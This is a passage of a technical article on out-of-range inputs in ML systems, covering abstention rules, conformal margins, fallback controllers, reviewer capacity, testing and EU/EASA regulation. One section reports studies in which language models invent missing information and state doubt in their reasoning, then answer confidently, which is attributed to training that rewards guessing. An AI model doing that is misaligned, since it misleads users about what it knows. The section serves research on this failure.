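Chow's rule extends naturally to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Let $q$ be the probability that an input is outside, and suppose the network is always wrong on such inputs. The system should then abstain when

$$q + (1-q)(1-p) > c$$

In the medical example, a case with $p = 0.98$ and $q = 0.01$ has an expected error of 0.03, which is below 0.05, so the software answers. If $q$ is 0.10, the expected error is 0.12 and the software refers the case, even though the classifier's confidence is the same.

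Estimating $q$ is difficult because it depends on what outside inputs look like and how common they are. *SCOD* (2024) proved that no algorithm can reliably learn the best rule from inside data alone without assumptions about the distributions. The paper's method also uses an unlabelled mixture of inside and outside inputs. This requirement is practical because a deployed system's logs are such a mixture.

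Earlier methods used less information. SIRC, from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), combines the classifier's confidence with a detector's signal, but *SCOD* found that this strategy isn't optimal. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) offers one method for teams with only in-distribution data and another for teams that also have a sample of out-of-distribution data.

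Li, Sha and colleagues use two thresholds, so the system answers only if both the detector's score and the classifier's confidence are high enough. On CIFAR-100 photographs mixed with very different images, the best combination reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 15% compared with confidence alone. When the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones, the reduction was only 3%. These figures are optimistic because they are based on the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data.

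Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds with one set of unfamiliar photographs and then testing on handwritten digits. The F1 score, which here rewards answering correctly and rejecting everything else, was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with the detector alone and 26.0 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9, so choosing them on photographs lowered the F1 score far more than adding the detector raised it.

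### What conformal prediction guarantees

The conformal method that limits a detector's false alarms can also put error margins around a network's predictions. For a network that forecasts electricity demand, the steps are:

1. Run the network on $n$ past days that it didn't train on, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, use the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the margin.

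With 99 days and a miss rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 megawatts, the range from 3 megawatts below the forecast to 3 above it will contain the true demand at least 90% of the time. As with false alarms, this holds for any network and any data distribution. A system can then abstain when the margin is too wide for the forecast to be useful.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hold even if the margin fails on every rare one. If 1% of days are out of range and the margin fails on all of them, the overall rate is still 90% as long as the margin works on 91% of the others. In this simple version, the margin is also the same width for every input, so a day at 46 °C gets the same 3 megawatts as a day at 20 °C.

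The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the $n$ past ones. If the share of hot days rises and the network makes larger errors on them, the margin will fail more often than promised. Weighting the past errors can correct for this, with

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{past}}(x)}$$

where the two densities describe how common an input is in use and in the past data. Suppose 20% of past days were hot but half of the new days are. Each hot day gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each mild day gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so an error on a hot day counts four times as much.

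This works only if the relationship between temperature and demand stays the same and the weights are accurate. If households install more air conditioners, demand at 35 °C will change, and weighting past temperatures cannot correct for that.

It also can't produce a useful margin for an input that is out of range. The calculation includes the new input's own weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. At 46 °C the past density is zero, so the new input's weight outweighs all the others and the margin becomes infinite. The system can keep the guarantee for such an input only by abstaining.

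### Base rates

Even an accurate detector can send mostly ordinary cases to the fallback. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 inputs are outside the range, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 outside inputs, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 ordinary ones. The fallback receives 59,000 cases, of which only 16% are outside the range. If the network would have handled half of those outside inputs correctly, only 8% of the referrals are outside inputs it would have got wrong.

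The next table shows how the numbers change with the false-alarm rate and the share of inputs outside the calibration range, assuming the detector catches 95% of those inputs.

| Share outside | False-alarm rate | Cases referred | Really outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 59,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 19,400 | 49% |
| 20% | 5% | 230,000 | 83% |

When inputs outside the calibration range are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate is the most effective way to reduce unnecessary referrals, but a stricter cut-off usually catches fewer of those inputs. At two minutes per case, 59,000 referrals take almost 2,000 hours. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in five cases out of six may start approving cases without looking carefully.

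The last row shows what can happen during a distribution shift. The detector is right much more often, but the fallback must handle almost four times as many cases.

### Safe actions and simpler controllers

Abstaining is useful only if something acceptable happens next. A shopping app can show no recommendation. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its software needs another way to control it.

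The Simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering, has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that engineers can't fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe. The switch has to hand over control before the system reaches a state where the simple controller can no longer keep it safe.

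For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks every half second, the car covers another 10 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over while an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. That distance rises to about 55 metres if the complex controller could be accelerating by 2 metres per second every second.

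This approach does not require judging whether an input is unusual or a prediction is wrong. An unfamiliar input is acceptable as long as the car can still stop in time. But the switch needs a reliable distance measurement, and if a faulty sensor reports 100 metres instead of 30, both controllers will fail. Dario and colleagues point out that independent measurements are particularly hard to obtain for computer vision, because there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

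### People with enough capacity

People can handle cases that no simple controller can, but only at a limited rate. Suppose ten reviewers take two minutes per case, so they can handle 300 cases an hour, and 200 arrive in a normal hour. If a shift in the inputs raises arrivals to 1,000 an hour for two hours, 1,400 cases will be waiting at the end, and a new case will wait almost five hours. Once arrivals return to normal, the team will need another 14 hours to clear the backlog.

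Average workload is a poor guide to how many reviewers a system needs, because distribution shifts often affect many inputs at once. For example, a storm reaches every sensor in a region, and a software update changes every camera of the same model. The system also needs a rule for cases that no reviewer answers in time, and that rule has to remain safe when thousands of cases trigger it together.

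Waymo's robotaxis may have run into this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when an outage left as many as 130,000 customers without power and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's account in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, which also caused a spike in requests. The resulting backlog caused delays that added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves, according to Smart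 Cities Dive (2025).

This closely matches the queueing example, since one event affected many cars and the requests arrived together. But it is only a possible case of out-of-range inputs. The cars had a rule for dark signals, and the account doesn't include what triggered their confirmation requests or how long they waited.

Waymo said it would update the software so that its cars cross such intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests would shorten the queue, but the cars would make more decisions without a check. The company also planned to improve its emergency procedures, which may help in events the new software doesn't cover.

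### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model can abstain in its reply, for example by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for a missing detail. Inputs that call for abstention often look ordinary. A question about how much medicine to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, can't be answered without the dog's weight, but it contains only familiar words, so a detector for unusual inputs would probably accept it.

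*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing information, outdated answers or no known answer. Some were mathematics and science questions with the background facts deleted and only the final question kept. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

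Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They were better at it on incomplete mathematics problems, but abstained less on questions about recent events.

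Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning generally increased accuracy but reduced abstention further. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) did increase abstention.

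*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain from unsolvable problems, even though they have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable. This suggests that better training could improve abstention without first giving the models more knowledge.

Chow's rule offers a plausible explanation. If training rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, then abstaining scores the same as an error, so $c$ is 1. The threshold is then zero, and guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

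This evidence is limited because another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also several generations old by late 2026, so the scores may not apply to current ones. A team that relies on a model to refer difficult questions should test whether the model refers unanswerable versions of the team's own users' questions. The team can make these by deleting a necessary fact from questions the model already answers correctly.

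## Choosing, testing and monitoring a policy

Before choosing a rule for out-of-range inputs, an engineer needs to know the consequences of abstaining, why inputs fall out of range, whether anything is known about the function beyond the data, and whether a usable baseline exists. The answers usually differ between features, so one rule for the whole network is rarely the best policy.

### A selection procedure

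1. For each feature, list the likely causes of out-of-range values, such as real extremes, faulty sensors, unit errors and software changes. Include attacks if outsiders can influence the input. Old fault reports are a good place to start.
2. Ask whether a contract, a physical law or other knowledge fixes the shape of the tail. If so, extrapolate by that rule.
3. Run the system with the learned component switched off. Consider masking only if the results are acceptable.
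4. Estimate the cost of a refusal, including the fallback's own errors and the load on it during a bad week.
5. Choose a rule for each feature and each inner layer, and the distance at which that rule stops applying.
6. Store the rules in the same file as the model.

For a network that forecasts a city's electricity demand, the result might look like this:

| Input | Likely cause of an out-of-range value | Rule |
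|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | Heatwave or faulty sensor | Extrapolate for up to 5 °C if a second station agrees, otherwise use a simpler forecast |
| Wind direction | A different convention, such as −10° for 350° | Wrap around |
| Hour of the day | Software error | Refuse |
| Number of customers | Growth of the city | Redesign the network to forecast demand per customer |
| Inputs to inner layers | Unusual combination of ordinary inputs | Clamp, and count how often |

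The policy also needs a rule for records with several out-of-range features, because clamping each feature separately can create an impossible combination of values. The simplest rule is to send those records to the fallback.

### A worked decision

Take the earlier function $x + 0.2x^2$ with a range that ends at 2. A true extreme of 3 gave an error of 2.0 with clamping and 0.2 with linear extrapolation. A faulty sensor that read 10 instead of 0.5 gave errors of 2.25 and 16.65. Let $q$ be the share of out-of-range readings that are true extremes, and suppose the rest are faults. The expected errors are

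$$\text{clamp: } 2.25 - 0.25q, \qquad \text{extrapolate: } 16.65 - 16.45q$$

If abstaining has a loss of 1.5 in the same units, clamping is never the best choice, because its loss is always at least 2.0. Linear extrapolation has a lower loss than abstaining only if $q$ exceeds about 0.92. If abstaining has a loss of 3 instead, clamping is best until $q$ reaches about 0.89, and linear extrapolation is best above that.

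Capping the extrapolation distance considerably reduces the error from a false reading. Suppose the software continues the straight line for 1 unit past the range and then holds the value. The true extreme still has an error of 0.2, but the output for the false reading falls from 17.2 to 4.6, which leaves an error of 4.05.

| Share of true extremes, $q$ | Clamp | Extrapolate without a cap | Extrapolate with a cap |
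|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.13 | 8.43 | 2.13 |
| 0.80 | 2.05 | 3.49 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 2.03 | 1.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.02 | 0.39 |

With the cap, if the penalty for abstaining is 1.5, extrapolation beats abstaining once $q$ exceeds 0.66. If the penalty is 3, extrapolation becomes the best choice at $q = 0.50$.

The software could also refuse any reading beyond the cap. If each refusal has a loss of 1.5, the expected loss is $1.5 - 1.3q$, which is lower than the loss from refusing everything if there are any true extremes ($q > 0$).

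The cap works well in this example because the true extreme is close to the range and the false reading is far from it. A sensor stuck at 3 would get past the cap and cause an error of 4.05. A true reading of 6 would have an error of 8.6 with the cap that holds the value, compared with 3.2 without it. The cap should therefore be based on how extreme the real quantity can get.

$q$ is the hardest number to obtain. Suppose a team investigated its last 50 out-of-range readings and found that 46 were real. Its estimate of $q$ would be 0.92, right at the first threshold, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.97. Over that range, the expected loss per reading from uncapped extrapolation falls from 3.33, more than twice the loss from abstaining, to 0.69. Compared with abstaining, extrapolation could increase the loss by more than it could reduce it, so the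 team should abstain until it has more evidence.

Checking a second sensor is often better than refining the estimate of what share of out-of-range readings are real. Suppose half of them are real, and a second sensor confirms 95% of the real ones but only 2% of the false ones. A confirmed reading is then 98% likely to be real, and an unconfirmed one only 5%. Extrapolating the confirmed readings and refusing the others gives an average loss of 1.03, compared with 1.5 for refusing them all.

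In all of these figures, an error of 16 counts eight times as much as an error of 2. If a large error could destroy a machine, the engineer should score errors by the cost of the damage instead of by their size.

### Storing the policy with the model

Kuznetsov's LUT-KAN files, which store the boundary convention and the out-of-range policy, are a good model to follow. A complete record would also include

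- the limits, in the units of the original feature
- the cap on extrapolation, if there is one
- the order in which the software checks, clamps and normalizes
- the treatment of missing and infinite values
- the source and dates of the calibration data

Stored limits can still get lost when an engineer loads the model. NVIDIA's guard keeps its limits in the checkpoint, the file that holds a model's trained parameters. If an engineer loads an older checkpoint without those limits into a model with the guard switched on, the limits keep their initial values until further training replaces them. Loading a guarded checkpoint into a model without the guard requires a setting that ignores unexpected entries, and the model then runs normally but without a range check.

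The team should therefore store reference inputs and their expected outputs with the policy, and run them on every new version of the software. The reference inputs should include values at each limit, because small differences between number formats matter there. LUT-KAN stores its grid points as 32-bit numbers, and the one nearest to 0.7 is about 0.69999999. If a 64-bit pipeline clips inputs to 0.7 and then compares them with this stored limit, every clipped value counts as out of range, even if the range includes its endpoints.

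### Testing the policy

**Errors inside and outside the range are best reported separately.** If the average error is 1 inside the range and 10 outside, and 2% of inputs are outside, the overall average is only 1.18. Kuznetsov separates the two groups and also reports the share of samples with at least one out-of-range value, which can be much higher than the share of individual values out of range. In the denial-of-service detector, about 2.3% of feature values were out of range. If the 78 features were independent, 84% of records would contain at least one such value. The true share is probably lower because features are correlated. A strict refusal rule would refuse that share of records.

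A policy should be tested on inputs well past the limit, for example by 10%, 50% and 200% of the width of the range. Correct outputs for such inputs are scarce, but a team can hold out extreme cases it already has, for example by removing the hottest 5% of days from the training data, retraining the network and testing it on those days. The test also needs many cases, because a policy that handles 30 out-of-range cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 10%.

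**Data should be split by time or site.** A random split puts neighbouring days, or records from the same machine, in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Ye's volatility study split by time, training each model on seven years of data, using the next year for validation and calibration, and testing on the year after that. Ye assigned each example to a year by the last day of its five-day forecast period, so a forecast made on 30 December counted towards the following year. This kept information from the test period from leaking into training through the targets.

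The study is less useful for testing extremes because its data covers only companies that are in the S&P 500 now. It leaves out those that failed or dropped out of the index, and their share prices probably included some of the largest swings.

**Inject sensor faults.** A team can take ordinary test records, alter one feature and keep the original correct output as the target. Useful alterations include

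- repeating the last reading for several hours
- converting Celsius to Fahrenheit
- swapping two sensors
- replacing a reading with the largest number that the format can hold

This provides the fault errors for the cost calculation. It also shows how many faults stay within the range and so won't trigger any range rule.

**Feedback systems should be tested in closed loop.** Stored inputs can't reveal instability, because the network's errors never affect the next input. The test also has to run long enough for instability to appear. Sanford and Clark's climate simulation with wind corrections ran for 38 days before it crashed, so a month-long test would have missed the failure. Testers should start from several different states, and force the fallback to take over and hand back control during the run. A rising rate of out-of-range inputs is an early sign of trouble.

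**Tests should cover special values**, including each limit, the next representable number on either side, positive and negative infinity, and missing values. Missing values are easy to mishandle. Clamping code often takes the larger of the input and the lower limit, then the smaller of that result and the upper limit. If either argument is "not a number" (NaN), NumPy's standard minimum and maximum functions return NaN, while the C functions *fmin* and *fmax* return the other argument. If the temperature network's range starts at −10 °C, the C version turns a missing reading stored as NaN into −10 °C, which looks like a valid reading from a cold day.

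### What to log and when to raise an alert

For each out-of-range input, the log should record the feature's name, its original value, the limit and the rule the software applied. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommends similar records in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The agency asks for enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, if possible, before it, and to follow long-term trends.

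From this log, the team can track how often each feature goes out of range, how far past the limit its values typically fall, and what shares of inputs the software clamps, masks or refuses. Many values slightly past the limit at every site suggest a real change in conditions, while a few enormous values from one device suggest a fault.

Alert thresholds have to allow for the number of features. Suppose a feature averages 10 out-of-range values a day, occurring independently. It will have 20 or more on about one day in 300. With 50 such features, a threshold of 20 would cause a false alert roughly every six days, while a threshold of 25 would cause less than one a year. Real out-of-range values come in clusters, so a team should check its thresholds against past logs.

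An alert for too few out-of-range values is also useful. If a feature that normally has 10 a day suddenly has none, someone may have added a clipping step before the check. The alert for refusals should go off before the fallback reaches capacity.

Some failures produce no out-of-range values, so the team should also compare the network's outputs with what happened. When outcomes arrive late or never, NVIDIA describes two alternatives for physics models. One measures how badly a prediction violates known equations, such as conservation of mass. The other measures how much predictions differ across several saved versions of the model or slightly different versions of the input shape. Neither measures the error directly. For example, several models can make the same wrong prediction.

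### When to recalibrate

A sustained rise in out-of-range values is a sensible trigger for recalibration if an independent source has confirmed it as real. New sensors, changes to preprocessing and a range that has become much too wide also justify recalibration. The trigger can come from outside the network, as when Ye compares each day's market spread with the previous year's maximum.

Widening the limits also requires retraining the network on confirmed examples with correct outputs and then running the full set of tests. The old model and its limits should remain available in case the new version performs worse.

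This retraining has to use the original input values from the log. If the log stores clamped values instead, a 46 °C day enters the training data as 40 °C, and the network learns to associate 40 °C with the demand of a 46 °C day.

Automatic recalibration is risky because it can make faulty data look normal. Suppose the software accepts values up to 5% above its limit and resets the limit each week to the largest value it accepted. A slowly failing sensor, or an attacker who sends a slightly larger value each week, could double the limit in 15 weeks and raise it to more than 12 times its original value in a year, without triggering a refusal.

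The software should compare new data with both the original calibration set and the latest one, and never widen a range past what is physically possible. New out-of-range records should stay out of the training data until a second source or a person has confirmed them. This slows the response to a real change, but the fallback can handle the extra cases in the meantime if it has enough capacity.

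### What regulators require

EASA uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a machine-learning component is meant to work. Its 2024 concept paper says developers should design the system to monitor whether inputs stay within this domain, in both range and distribution. A min-max check on each feature would cover only the range. The system should also monitor its outputs and its confidence in them, and record the results.

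EASA also wants users to have procedures for responding to these monitors, and to receive information about unsafe conditions in time to act. Logging a warning that no pilot sees would therefore not be enough. Under the monitoring objectives, the developer can choose among clamping, extrapolation and other responses.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. It covers only models that stay frozen after approval, which excludes networks that recalibrate themselves in flight.

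According to Stefani et al. (2026), developers also have to show that their tests cover the whole operational design domain. This is difficult when there are many input parameters. Ten parameters with ten levels each have 10 billion combinations, so a developer needs a convincing argument for testing far fewer.

EASA is developing more formal rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first part of a two-stage proposal according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) also opened a proposed new version of the concept paper for comments until August. This version adds systems that operate with no person present, which need an automatic fallback because they cannot hand over to a pilot.

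EASA (2026) suggests that, in early discussions, aviation authorities ask developers what their system should not be used for, whether its tests cover abnormal conditions, and how they will detect data drift after deployment. These questions are also useful outside aviation.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must limit the risk that biased outputs affect its future inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate training data, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

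Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limits and doesn't mention calibration ranges. It clearly covers a broken thermometer, but it is less clear whether a record heatwave counts as an error, a fault or an inconsistency. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the article.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a July 2026 EU amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 15, where product laws already give equal protection.

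Separate rules cover aircraft and machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its marketing submission. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For a network that reads medical scans, the plan might cover recalibration for a new scanner, with minimum accuracy levels set in advance.
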